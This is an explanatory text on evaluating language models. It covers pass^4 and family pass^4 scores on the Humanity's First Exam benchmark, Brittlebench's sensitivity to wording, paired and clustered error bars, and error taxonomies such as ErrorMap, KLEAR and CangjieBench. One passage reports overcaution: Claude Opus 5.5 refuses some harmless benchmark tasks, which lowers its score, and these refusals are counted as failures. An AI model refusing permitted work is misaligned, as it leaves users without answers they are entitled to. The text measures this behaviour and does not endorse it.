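For example, if a model gets a question right in five of six runs, pass^4 is 5/15, or 33%, because five of the 15 ways to choose four runs avoid the failed one. Its pass@4 is 100%, because any four runs include at least three successes. Raising the success rate to the fourth power would give 48% for pass^4. That shortcut overestimates pass^4 on average, because overestimating the success rate raises its fourth power by more than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it.

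### Humanity's First Exam

Humanity's First Exam, which Google DeepMind released in November 2026, combines reruns with altered questions. It has 544 prompts, 316 of which include an image. The prompts are grouped into 136 families, each with one original prompt, called the seed, and three variants. One seed shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many in the foreground have no steam rising from them.

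Kelly and colleagues drew up a list of 23 basic skills from social-media posts about elementary mistakes by new models. They then wrote new seeds, each of which had to test a single skill and make at least one of five models fail at least once in four attempts. It also had to be easy to explain, solvable without special knowledge, and surprising when a leading model got it wrong.

The variants rename things, reorder clauses or change the layout of an image. They keep the seed's logic and intended difficulty, but the correct answer may change. Each variant had to make at least one model fail.

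This produced 315 families, and further checks removed more than half of them. Four people attempted each seed without digital tools, and 64 families were removed because fewer than three of the four succeeded. An audit then removed 115 more for ambiguity, wrong answers or variants that had changed the task. Finally, the team dropped one variant from every remaining family, leaving four prompts in each.

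Kelly and colleagues ran 18 models six times on each prompt. Their main score is family pass^4.

| Model | pass@1 (%) | pass@4 (%) | pass^4 (%) | Family pass^4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 97.9 | 97.5 | 92.4 ± 4.3 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3 | 98.4 | 95.8 | 86.9 ± 5.2 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 97.9 | 95.6 | 85.8 ± 5.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8 | 98.0 | 94.9 | 83.4 ± 5.8 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 97.0 | 93.8 | 80.5 ± 6.4 |
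| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2 | 94.2 | 87.8 | 63.0 ± 7.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7 | 83.6 | 52.6 | 18.6 ± 6.0 |

The top five models, shown in the first five rows, average 85.8% on family pass^4. Small differences in single-try accuracy (pass@1) become large ones on this score. Claude Opus 5.5 is 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on pass@1 but 29.4 points behind on family pass^4.

The "4" in family pass^4 is the number of attempts at each prompt. A family has four prompts, so the model has to get 16 answers right. A model with 97% accuracy and independent errors would score only 0.97^16, or 61%. The top models do much better than this because their errors cluster. A reader who assumed four answers would calculate 0.97^4, or 88.5%, which is close to the observed 85.8%, and wrongly conclude that the errors are nearly independent.

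Gemini 4 Carbon's errors cluster more within individual prompts than across the prompts in a family. If its errors were independent between runs, its 95.6% accuracy would give a pass^4 of 83.5%, but the observed figure is 93.8%, so when it fails a prompt, it tends to fail the same prompt again. Kelly and colleagues then calculate the expected figure if failures on the four prompts in a family were independent of each other. This is 0.938 to the fourth power, or 77.4%, only about 3 points below the observed 80.5%, so failure on one prompt hardly predicts failure on the others in its family.

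Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely fail these tasks for lack of ability, because nearly every model gets at least one answer right in every family. This is weak evidence, since a model could fail three of the four prompts every time and still meet that standard.

The scores on single prompts are more informative, and for the best model they suggest the opposite. GPT-6.2 Astra's pass@1 and pass@4 are almost identical, so extra attempts hardly help. Nearly all its errors are on a few prompts that it repeatedly gets wrong. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite is much more erratic, with a 31-point gap between pass@4 and pass^4. A user could improve Flash-Lite's results by running it several times and taking the most common answer, but this would do little for Astra.

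Some of those prompts may be harder than the others in their families. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, with 78 wrong answers in 108 runs. The other three prompts together produced only 11 wrong answers. The variant passed a manual audit, but people attempted only the seeds, so nobody knows how often people would get the variant wrong.

There is also no human score for family pass^4. People got 90.8% of the final seeds right on a single attempt. If they slipped independently at that rate on each of the 16 answers, they would score about 21%. People working carefully would probably do better, and a calculator would prevent some slips. But even tasks that look trivial can produce low scores when one slip in 16 counts as failure, so the models' scores don't show that the models are less reliable than people.

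Refusals have a large effect for the same reason. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer in only 1.6% of runs, but this lowered its family pass^4 from 67.4% to 63.0%. Kelly and colleagues count refusals as failures because the tasks are harmless.

Each prompt was included only if a model failed it, so the prompts are not a random sample of easy questions. None of the 18 evaluated models was a filter model, so this selection did not directly penalise them. But their outputs influenced the audit and the choice of which variants to drop, and the team often dropped the variant that models found easiest. The scores are therefore probably lower than they would be on everyday tasks of this kind.

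### Brittlebench

Family pass^4 combines accuracy, variation between runs and sensitivity to wording in one number. To isolate sensitivity to wording, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, applied meaning-preserving alterations to eight existing benchmarks. The alterations fall into four groups:

- word-level changes, such as typos, split words and extra spaces
- padding, which puts spaces, quotation marks or blank lines around the prompt
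- added context, such as a persona or an emotional phrase
- paraphrases, which GPT-4o wrote.

Romanou and colleagues checked samples of the altered questions with a language model and had three experts review the riskiest types. The judges found that 99.8% of the cases kept all the information needed to answer.

The next table gives drops in percentage points, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks. Each figure is for the most damaging alteration in its group.

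| Model | Word-level | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The study's headline figure, a drop of up to about 21%, is Llama 3.1-8B's result for padding. It comes from the worst type of padding for the most fragile model, so it is a poor guide to a typical case. Taking the worst result in each group also exaggerates the drops somewhat, especially in groups with many alterations. But random variation can't plausibly explain a drop of 21.6 points averaged over six benchmarks, and the word-level drops are consistent across models.

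The effects of alterations can accumulate. When Romanou and colleagues applied two in succession to MMLU questions, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell by as much as 45%. The order of the alterations also made a difference.

Their main contribution is a way of splitting the variation in a model's results into two parts. Let *Y* be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let *p* be the share of versions of a question that the model answers correctly. Then

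variance of *Y* = variance of *p* between questions + average of *p*(1 − *p*).

The variance of *p* measures how much questions differ in difficulty, because it is large when the model gets some questions right in every version and others wrong in every version. The average of *p*(1 − *p*) measures sensitivity to wording, because it is zero when each question has the same result in every version. Romanou and colleagues divide this average by the total variance to get a brittleness score.

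If a model always gets six out of ten questions right, always gets two wrong, and gets the other two right in half the versions, its accuracy is 70%. The total variance is therefore 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. The two unstable questions contribute 2 × 0.25 ÷ 10, or 0.05, so the brittleness score is 0.05 ÷ 0.21, or 24%.

On the real benchmarks, the score was around half for most of the open models and above a quarter for the two commercial ones. Because the score is a share of the variation, a high score doesn't necessarily mean that a model is unreliable. If a model always gets 98 of 100 questions right and gets the other two right half the time, its accuracy is 99% but its brittleness score is 51%. That model is much more dependable than the one in the previous example. By contrast, a model that guesses at random on every question has a brittleness score of 100%.

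This makes the scores for whole benchmarks hard to interpret. Wording accounted for more than half the variance on MMLU and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Romanou and colleagues suggest that the models have become equally competent on these benchmarks, so wording is the main source of differences. That is plausible for MMLU, but on GPQA it is at least as likely that the smaller models were guessing.

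A single alteration also changed the order of the six open models in 63% of cases, counting even swaps between two nearly tied models. When the prompt had no worked examples, the correlation between the old and new rankings (where 1 means an identical order) was 0.63 to 0.67 for quotation marks and blank lines, and 0.87 to 0.91 for split words and spaces around punctuation.

The study's main limitation is that it ran each version of a question only once. A model that has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, whatever the wording, will get some versions right and others wrong, and the formula will count this variation as an effect of wording. Romanou and colleagues therefore call their figure an upper bound. The problem is probably small for Claude, which they ran at temperature zero, a setting that removes most of the randomness from its answers. Running each version several times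 would make it possible to separate the variation due to the question, the wording and chance.

They also tested whether step-by-step reasoning makes a model less sensitive to wording. Reasoning made Claude Opus 4.5 more accurate, but only reduced its average drop under three word-level alterations from 2.79 to 2.38 points. This 0.4-point change is too small to be of much practical use and could be partly noise.

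More reasoning had a much larger effect on Humanity's First Exam. Gemini 4 Carbon's family pass^4 rose from 63.1% at low effort to 80.5% at high effort. But its single-try accuracy also rose, from 90.9% to 95.6%, and family pass^4 depends on accuracy as well as stability. The two results are compatible if reasoning mostly helps models solve more questions, rather than making them less sensitive to changes of wording.

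### Whether robustness comes with accuracy

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) argue in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* that models become robust largely by getting better at a task, so researchers may not need to put so much effort into measuring robustness separately.

One study tested nine models on 100 questions from each of six datasets. The datasets ranged from film reviews, which the models classified as positive or negative, to GPQA. Each question appeared in 24 configurations, which varied the wording, the worked examples, the temperature and the amount of noise in the prompt. A model counted as robust on a question only if it gave the same answer in all 24. Across models and datasets, accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in the share of questions on which a model was robust. On the film reviews, for example, accuracy was 95 to 97% and models were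 robust on 81 to 94% of the reviews.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also compared these results with a random baseline, which assumes that a model has the same chance of success on every question in every configuration. That baseline predicts consistency on only 33 to 54% of the film reviews. It is a weak comparison because real questions differ in difficulty, so a model makes most of its errors on the hard ones and gets the others consistently right. Any model whose errors cluster will exceed the baseline, as the top models exceeded the 61% on Humanity's First Exam.

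The 92.4% is also less impressive than it sounds, because much of the pattern comes from comparing very easy datasets with very hard ones. Models with similar accuracy on the same dataset sometimes differed greatly in consistency. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were one point apart in accuracy, but the larger model was consistent on 78% of questions and the smaller on 56%. On MMLU, a 6-point difference in accuracy went with a 40-point difference in consistency.

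Brittlebench offers similar evidence. Averaged over the four groups of alterations, GPT-5 lost 5.1 points and Qwen3-32B lost 3.6, although GPT-5 was more accurate on the original questions. But Romanou and colleagues limited GPT-5 to minimal reasoning, so this comparison may be unfair to it.

The results on Humanity's First Exam fit the argument better. Gemini 4 Neon and GPT-6 Astra both have 96.8% single-try accuracy, and their family pass^4 scores are within 2.4 points of each other. But for about one family in six or seven, each model still fails at least once in a typical set of 16 answers. Accuracy may therefore predict which of two models is more robust, but even a model with high accuracy may not be robust enough for unsupervised use.

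Ishraq and colleagues tested a related idea, that a model's success is more robust on problems it finds easy. They trained a simple predictor to estimate, from a model's internal state, how much reasoning a problem would need. They then measured how often it rated a robust problem as easier than a spurious one, where chance is 50%. The rate was 88% on olympiad problems, with an interval from 71% to 100%. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it was 35%, so the problems rated easier were more often the spurious ones.

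They attribute most of the reversal to rewrites that move a problem to a new setting. The dataset's makers had applied these rewrites to 88% of the easiest MATH problems but only 45% of the hardest. On the 39 MATH problems without such a rewrite, the olympiad pattern returned. This explanation is plausible, but they chose that subset after seeing the reversal, and the olympiad result is based on just 34 cases. Many of the olympiad labels also depended on whether the model noticed a contradictory premise, which is a different skill from giving the same answer to a reworded question.

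A fair test of whether robustness is partly separate from accuracy would compare models with the same accuracy on the same original questions, running each version several times to measure chance variation. If robustness is partly separate, some models should have larger drops than equally accurate ones, by more than chance would explain, and the same models should do so across datasets. Otherwise, the drops should differ by no more than chance would explain. The test should include leading closed models, which Ashury-Tahan and colleagues left out to save money, and alterations found by searching for ones that make a model fail.

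Until someone runs this test, the evidence supports only part of the argument. Accuracy is a good first guide to robustness against mild changes, and evaluators should expect fragile results on tasks a model has not mastered. The gpt-oss results are a strong reason to keep measuring robustness directly, because anyone choosing between those two models on accuracy alone would have missed a 22-point difference in consistency.

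### Error bars for a drop

In the 500-question example, accuracy fell from 90% to 86%. The usual way to express uncertainty is a 95% interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. If the original and altered questions were two unrelated samples, the standard error of the drop would be

√(0.90 × 0.10 ÷ 500 + 0.86 × 0.14 ÷ 500) = 0.0205.

The drop would then be 4 points, plus or minus 4.0, which is barely distinguishable from zero.

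But each altered question has an original, and a question that is hard in one version is usually hard in the other. The evaluator can use this by looking at the change for each question. The 460 questions with unchanged results cancel out, leaving the 30 that turned wrong and the 10 that turned right. If *b* answers turn wrong and *c* turn right among *n* questions, the standard error is

√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² ÷ *n*) ÷ *n*.

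Here that is √(40 − 0.8) ÷ 500, or 0.0125. The drop is now 4 points, plus or minus 2.5, so the evaluator can be fairly confident that it is real. A simple check supports this. If the alteration had no overall effect, each changed answer would be as likely to go from right to wrong as from wrong to right, and a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would occur only about once in 450 tests.

Pairing only requires the evaluator to keep the result for every question. It helps less when many answers change in both directions. If 60 answers had turned wrong and 40 had turned right, the drop would still be 4 points, but the margin would be 3.9, barely smaller than for unrelated samples.

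The same method works for comparing two models on the same questions. On Humanity's First Exam, GPT-6.2 Astra leads GPT-6.2 Sol by 5.5 points on family pass^4. Combining their separate margins of error as if the models had answered different questions gives a margin of error of 6.7 points for that lead. A paired calculation would probably give a smaller one, since both models answered the same 136 families.

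### Several variants of one question

If an evaluator writes ten altered versions of each of 50 questions, the resulting 500 questions provide less information than 500 unrelated ones, because a model that fails one version is more likely to fail the others. Error bars calculated as if the 500 questions were independent will be too narrow.

If each original has *m* versions and the correlation between results on versions of the same original is *r*, the variance of the average is larger than it would be for unrelated questions by a factor of

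1 + (*m* − 1)*r*.

With ten versions and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 3.7, so the 500 questions give only as much precision as about 135 unrelated ones. The margin on a score of 86% grows from 3.0 points to 5.9. Even an unlimited number of versions of the same 50 originals would match only about 167 unrelated questions, so it is better to write new originals than more versions. This applies especially to template-based tests such as GSM-Symbolic, which has 50 versions of each question.

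For the 12 best models on Humanity's First Exam, the correlation between results on prompts from the same family ranged from 0.09 to 0.20. The 544 prompts therefore give about as much information as 340 to 430 independent ones.

The simplest correction is to average the drop over all versions of each original and calculate the standard error from those averages. Another is the clustered bootstrap that Kelly and colleagues used. A program draws 136 families at random, allowing repeats, and calculates the score. It does this thousands of times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores. Drawing whole families keeps related prompts together.

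In 2024, Evan Miller of Anthropic recommended paired and clustered standard errors for language-model evaluations. On some popular benchmarks, he found clustered standard errors more than three times as large as the ordinary ones. After a correction that large, an apparently clear difference between two models can fall within the margin of error.

### Small samples

The usual formula for a confidence interval fails on small tests, particularly when scores are close to 0 or 100%. If a model answers all 20 questions correctly, the formula gives 100% plus or minus zero, which would mean the model could never fail. If the model answers 19 correctly, the interval runs from 85% to an impossible 105%. In 2025, Sam Bowyer, Laurence Aitchison and Desi Ivanova argued against using this formula with fewer than a few hundred questions.

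The Wilson interval is a good alternative. It contains every true accuracy reasonably compatible with the observed score. For 20 right answers out of 20, it runs from 84% to 100%, and for 19 out of 20, from 76% to 99%. Kelly and colleagues used it where models had solved all 136 families at least once. In that case it runs from 97.3% to 100%, while the bootstrap would have given an interval of zero width because every random draw also scores 100%.

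The AIMO competition shows how little a very small test can establish. On a hidden set of 14 cases, Ishraq and colleagues' predictor was right 10 times, and a baseline that gave a fixed answer for each model was right 9 times. The Wilson interval for 10 out of 14 runs from 45% to 88%. Ishraq and colleagues acknowledge that a difference of one or two cases is weak evidence.

### Many comparisons

An evaluator who tests 20 alterations, each at the usual 5% level, should expect a false alarm. If none of the alterations has any effect and the tests are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one looks significant.

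The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so with 20 alterations the threshold is 0.25%. The split of 30 to 10 in the example has a probability of 0.22% and would just pass. If the evaluator had tried the same 20 alterations on eight models, the threshold for 160 tests would be 0.03%, and the same result would fail.

With many tests, the Bonferroni correction will miss real weaknesses. When the aim is to find weaknesses that deserve another look, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is often more suitable, because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported results instead of trying to prevent them all. Whichever method evaluators use, they have to count every alteration they tried, including those they left out of the published table. They can avoid most of the loss of sensitivity from correcting for many tests by naming one main comparison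 before they see any results.

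## Sorting the errors and finding their causes

A significant drop shows that an alteration lowers accuracy, but not why. The 30 answers that turned wrong in the 500-question example could be due to misread negations, arithmetic mistakes or a quirk of the grader, and each needs a different remedy. Evaluators therefore read the wrong answers and sort them into an error taxonomy, a defined set of categories. A category describes what went wrong in an answer, but evaluators need an experiment to show the cause.

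### From wrong answers to categories

The work goes in this order.

1. Set aside item defects (HLE-Verified's 19 categories are a useful checklist), right answers that the grader rejected, refusals, and answers in the wrong format. Count each group separately, including refusals like those of Claude 4.6 Opus on scrambled text.
2. Draw a random sample of the remaining errors.
3. Read each one and note in a few words where it first goes wrong, then group the notes into categories.
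4. Write a definition of each category, with an example and a rule for errors that fit two categories.
5. Have two people label a fresh sample independently.
6. Measure their agreement before they discuss any differences. If it is low, rewrite the definitions and repeat step 5 with new errors.
7. Report each category's share of the errors, with an interval.

The sample has to be large enough to include the rarer kinds of error. A category that makes up 1% of the errors has a 37% chance of being absent from a random sample of 100, but a 2% chance with a sample of 385. *Doc2CI* (2026), a study of configuration files that language models wrote for software projects, used a sample of 385, which also keeps the margin of error on any share within 5 percentage points. But it balanced the sample across models instead of weighting it by how much each model produced, so its six categories show the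 range of faults but not how common they are.

Suppose the two annotators agree on 80% of the errors and would agree on 50% by chance. Cohen's kappa, the measure used earlier for reviewers of altered questions, is then (0.80 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50), or 0.6. First attempts often score lower. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026), a pilot round gave a kappa of 0.3 to 0.4, largely because some cases were borderline and annotators interpreted the finer categories differently. The study also reports agreement between a person and a language model separately from agreement between people, which is good practice because the two can differ greatly.

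If 60 of 200 sampled errors are arithmetic slips, their share is 30%, with a Wilson interval of 24% to 37%. If several errors come from the same question, this interval needs the same correction for clustering as the interval for a robustness drop.

Comparing each error type's share of all errors can mislead when models differ in accuracy. Suppose an old model makes 100 errors on 1,000 questions, 40 of them in logic, and a new model makes 50 errors, 30 of them in logic. The share of errors in logic has risen from 40% to 60%, even though the new model makes fewer logic errors. Evaluators should therefore also report the number of errors of each type per 1,000 questions.

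Many evaluators now let a language model do the labelling and check a sample by hand. In *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding* (2026), one author audited 60 random passages for each label a model had assigned. The author judged each passage on its own content and used the model's explanation only to find the relevant words and classify mistakes, because a persuasive explanation could sway the verdict. An audit like this finds labels the model applied wrongly, but to find labels it missed, the evaluator also has to sample passages the model left unlabelled.

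### How the instructions shape the labels

*Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026) shows how much a category's share of errors can depend on the labelling procedure. The study began as an error analysis of 12 models on maths word problems in 11 languages. Its main category was "compositional collapse", in which a model identifies a necessary part of the problem but then drops or misuses it. Claude Sonnet 5 checked every answer for evidence of each category, and a program then gave each wrong answer a single label. Under this procedure, collapse was the most common failure in all 12 models.

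The result depended on the order in which the program tested the categories. Half of the 1,546 wrong answers had evidence for more than one category, and the program assigned each answer to the first category that fitted. Across the six possible orders, the share of errors assigned to collapse ranged from 26% to 76%. An evaluator can avoid this problem by reporting the percentage of errors that show evidence of each category and letting the percentages add up to more than 100%.

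Beesetty then had native speakers read 179 of the answers. They agreed almost perfectly with Claude on which answers were correct (kappa 0.93), but their agreement on whether the 142 wrong ones showed collapse was barely better than chance (0.09). A second group of native speakers labelled the same 142 answers to test whether the category was too vague to use. The two groups agreed with a kappa of 0.66 on the 121 answers for which they gave a definite verdict.

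The prompt was the main problem. It defined collapse more broadly than the instructions people received, and it told Claude to look for every type of failure in every answer. When the same model was given the human instructions word for word, its agreement with the second group rose from 0.15 to 0.64 on the 106 answers it could label definitely. This is convincing evidence that a labelling prompt needs testing against human labels, but it comes from one category and only eight underlying maths problems. Both groups of readers also saw the same example, which may have helped them agree.

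The study also shows why defective items must be removed before errors are sorted. In one problem, a character's 702 puppies have spots, but the Bengali and Chinese translations of this problem and a related one left the spots out. The translated text supported an answer of 11%, while the answer key gave 89%. Claude labelled 27 of the 32 wrong answers to these problems as collapse, whereas the two groups of readers gave that label to 4 and 8. Without the readers, the study would have reported a translation fault as a weakness in the models' reasoning.

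### ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas

In *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026) automated the whole procedure. ErrorMap is their method, and ErrorAtlas is the general taxonomy they built with it.

1. An analyst model receives a question, the reference answer if there is one, a wrong answer, and up to three correct answers by other models.
2. It lists what a correct answer requires and checks the wrong answer against each requirement, quoting the relevant text.
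3. It names the first major error in a short label and a summary. Later mistakes often follow from the first, so they don't get labels of their own.
4. A model reads the labels in batches and groups them into categories with written definitions, which it revises after each batch and reviews at the end.
5. A model assigns each error to a category. Steps 4 and 5 can then run again inside each category to produce subcategories.

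One problem asks for all triples of positive whole numbers whose cubes add up to 2001. A model found 10, 10 and 1 in all three possible orders, but gave only one in its final answer. The analyst labelled this "Incomplete solution set".

For ErrorAtlas, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues sampled about 10% of the failures of 83 models on 35 datasets, which gave roughly 7,000 errors. They used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to analyse the errors, which produced 17 categories. The table shows the eight most common, and its last column covers three difficult benchmarks, MMLU-Pro, GPQA and Omni-MATH.

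| Category | All 35 datasets (%) | Three difficult benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Missing required element | 15.6 | 8 |
| Misinterpreted specification | 11.5 | 6 |
| Logical reasoning | 9.1 | 35 |
| Incorrect identification | 9.0 | 12 |
| Computation | 8.5 | 22 |
| Output formatting | 7.7 | under 1 |
| Irrelevant content | 7.1 | under 1 |
| Factual error | 5.7 | 3 |

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues emphasise the top two rows, incomplete answers and misread instructions, because researchers have studied them much less than faulty reasoning. But the ranking depends on the choice of datasets, as the second column shows. ErrorAtlas includes many medical, table-reading and tool-use tasks, in which an answer can easily leave something out.

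They also report that about 44% of the errors on the three difficult benchmarks were mainly technical and had little to do with reasoning. That share seems too high, because computation and counting errors make up more than half of it, and the definition of a computation error includes "faulty derivations", which most mathematicians would call faulty reasoning.

Most of the evidence that the labels are right comes from another model, Qwen2.5-72B, which accepted 91% of the analyst's explanations. When it had to choose between the assigned category and a random alternative, it chose the assigned one 92% of the time. The second figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because guessing would score 50% and a random alternative is often easy to reject.

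MMLU-Pro's creators sorted GPT-4o's errors on the benchmark by hand, attributing 39% to reasoning, 35% to missing knowledge and 12% to calculation. ErrorMap produced a similar distribution. This is encouraging, but two annotators can report the same shares while disagreeing about nearly every error. A stronger test would have people and ErrorMap label the same errors and use kappa to measure their agreement.

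Rewording the analyst's prompt often changed the labels. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues read 100 pairs of labels from the original and reworded prompts and found that 25% named a different error, while the rest differed only in detail or scope. The broad categories were more stable: a new run with a reworded prompt and a larger sample reproduced 88% of them, though a run with a smaller model and half the original sample reproduced only 52%. ErrorMap is therefore good for discovering what kinds of error exist, but much less reliable for deciding what went wrong in a particular answer.

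None of the 17 categories is for faulty questions, so defects in test items are probably counted as model errors. In one published example of a missing element, the question is "what does tasmar contain". The model named the active ingredient of this Parkinson's drug, but the reference answer also lists the inactive ingredients. The question doesn't clearly ask for them, so this failure may be due to a flaw in the benchmark.

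ErrorMap also relies on the model's written reasoning, which may not reflect the process that produced its answer. When a model gives only a final answer, ErrorMap has no reasoning to analyse.

### KLEAR and CangjieBench

Two other studies use narrower taxonomies. *KLEAR* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the errors of three Korean models on 7,340 multiple-choice questions about Korean culture, language and professional knowledge. *Can LLM Coding Assistants Support Emerging Programming Languages?* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CangjieBench, which has 248 programming tasks in Cangjie, a language released in 2024 for apps on the HarmonyOS operating system.

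| | KLEAR | CangjieBench |
|---|---|---|
| Errors sorted | 5,808 | 10,941 |
| Categories | 13 types in three groups | 7, mostly from one author's reading of 788 GPT-5 failures |
| Annotator | GPT-5.4 | GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6, from two companies |
| Main evidence | The model's written reasoning and a worked solution | Compiler and runtime messages |
| Largest category | Knowledge, 59% | Syntax borrowed from other languages, 59% |

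In KLEAR, 3,422 errors were failures of knowledge, mostly wrongly recalled facts. Another 1,736 were failures of application, in which the model had the relevant rule but misused it, usually by misjudging when it applies. The other 650 included 342 faulty questions and 262 missing or invalid answers. Excluding these 650 errors, knowledge accounts for 66% of the total and application for 34%.

The two CangjieBench annotators gave the same label to about 99% of the failures, with kappa of at least 0.98. Compiler messages probably explain most of this agreement, because a message such as "unknown function" nearly determines the category. CangjieBench's weak point is its categories, which come from one person's reading of one model's errors. Agreement between annotators cannot show whether a second person would have drawn the same category boundaries. KLEAR's annotator consulted worked solutions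 from GPT-5.4 itself, so a mistake in a solution could easily have passed into the label.

### Testing a suspected cause

*The Architecture of Errors (2026)* warns against confusing observed failures with the categories researchers sort them into, the hidden failure modes that produce them, or the fixes. A single fix often helps with several categories, so the categories don't match causes one-to-one.

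To test a suspected cause, the evaluator changes only that factor and predicts which answers will change. Suppose a model seems to overlook negation in the clips problem. The evaluator can replace "in May she did not sell any" with "in May she sold zero". If negation is the cause, the wrong answers should become right, while the same kind of rewording should make no difference in questions without a negation. The evaluator needs new items for this test, because she used the old ones to form the hypothesis, and needs to rerun the unchanged items to separate the effect of the change from chance.

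If several questions need the same piece of knowledge, a model should tend to get them all right or all wrong. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for such patterns across 24 models, and the largest looked like a possible sign of shared gaps in knowledge. Ali then rotated the answer options so that the correct answer moved to a different letter. The pattern followed the letter rather than the question, so the cause was a preference for certain letters. The pattern also depended on a single small model, Llama-3.2-1B.

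Similarly, if KLEAR's labels are right, giving a model the relevant knowledge should remove its knowledge errors but leave most of its application errors. Kim and colleagues tested this with two of the models on 702 questions. The added knowledge corrected 91% and 85% of the errors labelled as wrong recall, but also 76% and 79% of those labelled as misjudging when a rule applies. The difference is in the predicted direction but small, so the label is of little use for predicting what would fix a particular error. Perhaps many "application" errors were really gaps in knowledge, or perhaps stating the rule in the prompt also made it easier to apply.

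Kim and colleagues got better evidence from a second experiment, which kept the required knowledge the same but made it harder to apply. For each source question, a model listed the facts and rules involved and wrote new questions that needed nothing else. People then checked the new questions. Thirty source questions had versions at three levels. At the lowest level, the question states how the rule fits the case. At the middle level, the solver has to work out whether the rule applies, and at the highest, choose between competing rules. The share of the three Korean models' errors that were application errors rose from 37% at the lowest level to 60% at the middle and 77% at the highest.

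When eight models received the relevant facts for all 287 new questions, seven scored at least 83% at the middle level, but accuracy at the highest level ranged from 63% to 94%. Hints about how the rules relate to one another raised accuracy at that level by a further 3 to 15 points. This is good evidence that applying knowledge is a separate difficulty from knowing the facts. The size of the effect is less certain, because the new set includes only questions that a weaker model got wrong.

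CangjieBench provides the most successful test of a cause. Cheng and colleagues suspected that models failed because they didn't know the syntax of Cangjie, a programming language, so they added a short syntax guide to the prompt. With the guide, GPT-5's success rate at writing programs from a description rose from 5% to 50%. Across all six models, failures caused by syntax from other languages fell from about 1,190 to 280.

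Other kinds of failure became more common. Calls to functions that don't exist rose from about 175 to 330, and logic errors rose from fewer than 10 to nearly 90. The guide probably exposed these errors rather than causing them, because a program that doesn't compile never reaches the tests, so a syntax error hides any faults in its logic. Any taxonomy that records only the first error, as ErrorMap does, misses the errors behind it, so fixing the largest category will often reveal others.

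Better results on new questions can also show that a taxonomy is useful. In *Error Taxonomy-Guided Prompt Optimization*, Singh, Yadav and Blanco (2026) had a model sort errors on one set of questions and write advice about the most common types. They ignored any category that appeared in only one problem. Adding the advice to the prompt raised GPT-4.1-mini's average accuracy on six separate test sets from 66.1% to 69.1%. A competing prompt-improvement method without a taxonomy reached 67.7%, so about half of the gain may not depend on having one. Singh and colleagues also added all the advice at once, so the result doesn't show that they identified the right cause for any particular category.

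### Searching for subgroups with many errors

An evaluator can search for groups of similar questions on which a model does unusually badly, instead of sorting individual errors. Researchers call such a group an error slice. According to *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025), a slice's error rate has to exceed the average by a set margin, and its questions have to be similar enough for a person to see what they have in common.

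*HiBug2* (2025) describes two ways of finding slices in image data. Early methods converted each failed image into a list of numbers, grouped images with similar numbers, and then had a person or a captioning model describe each group. *HiBug2* instead starts by generating descriptive attributes that matter for the task, such as the lighting in a photograph, and then looks for those that go with many errors. This makes the groups easier to interpret, but the method can find only weaknesses that the attributes describe. For language models, *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025) has a person check whether selected examples belong to a suspected slice, and uses the answers to refine the slice. Its experiments cover only the detection of toxic text.

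A group of similar failures isn't necessarily a weakness. If 30% of a model's errors are on geometry questions, but geometry also makes up 30% of the test, the model is no worse on geometry than on the rest of the test. The evaluator has to compare each group's error rate with the average, which means counting the right answers too.

A wide search will also find groups with high error rates by chance. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of error on every question, and a program examines 200 separate groups of 20 questions. About nine groups will have an error rate of 25% or more, although none is harder than the rest. A language model can probably write a plausible description of each one. The remedy is to search one half of the questions, write down a rule for which questions belong to the group, and then measure the error rate on matching questions in the other half.

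*GH-ESD* (2025) points out that strict group boundaries make the results sensitive to noise. It scores how well each example fits a description and checks whether errors become steadily more common as the fit improves. A steady rise is less likely to occur by chance than a high error rate in a single group.

Researchers often test these methods on data with known slices. The measure in *CB-SLICE* (2026) pairs each known slice with the closest group the method found and counts how many of that group's top ten examples belong to the slice. This shows whether a method finds real weaknesses, but does not penalise it for also reporting 50 meaningless groups. Someone using that method on new data would have no easy way to tell the real weaknesses from the meaningless groups.

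### When different models make the same mistakes

Many models may share the same most common wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so random choices among them would have matched 33% of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. Models from the same company chose the same wrong answer more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

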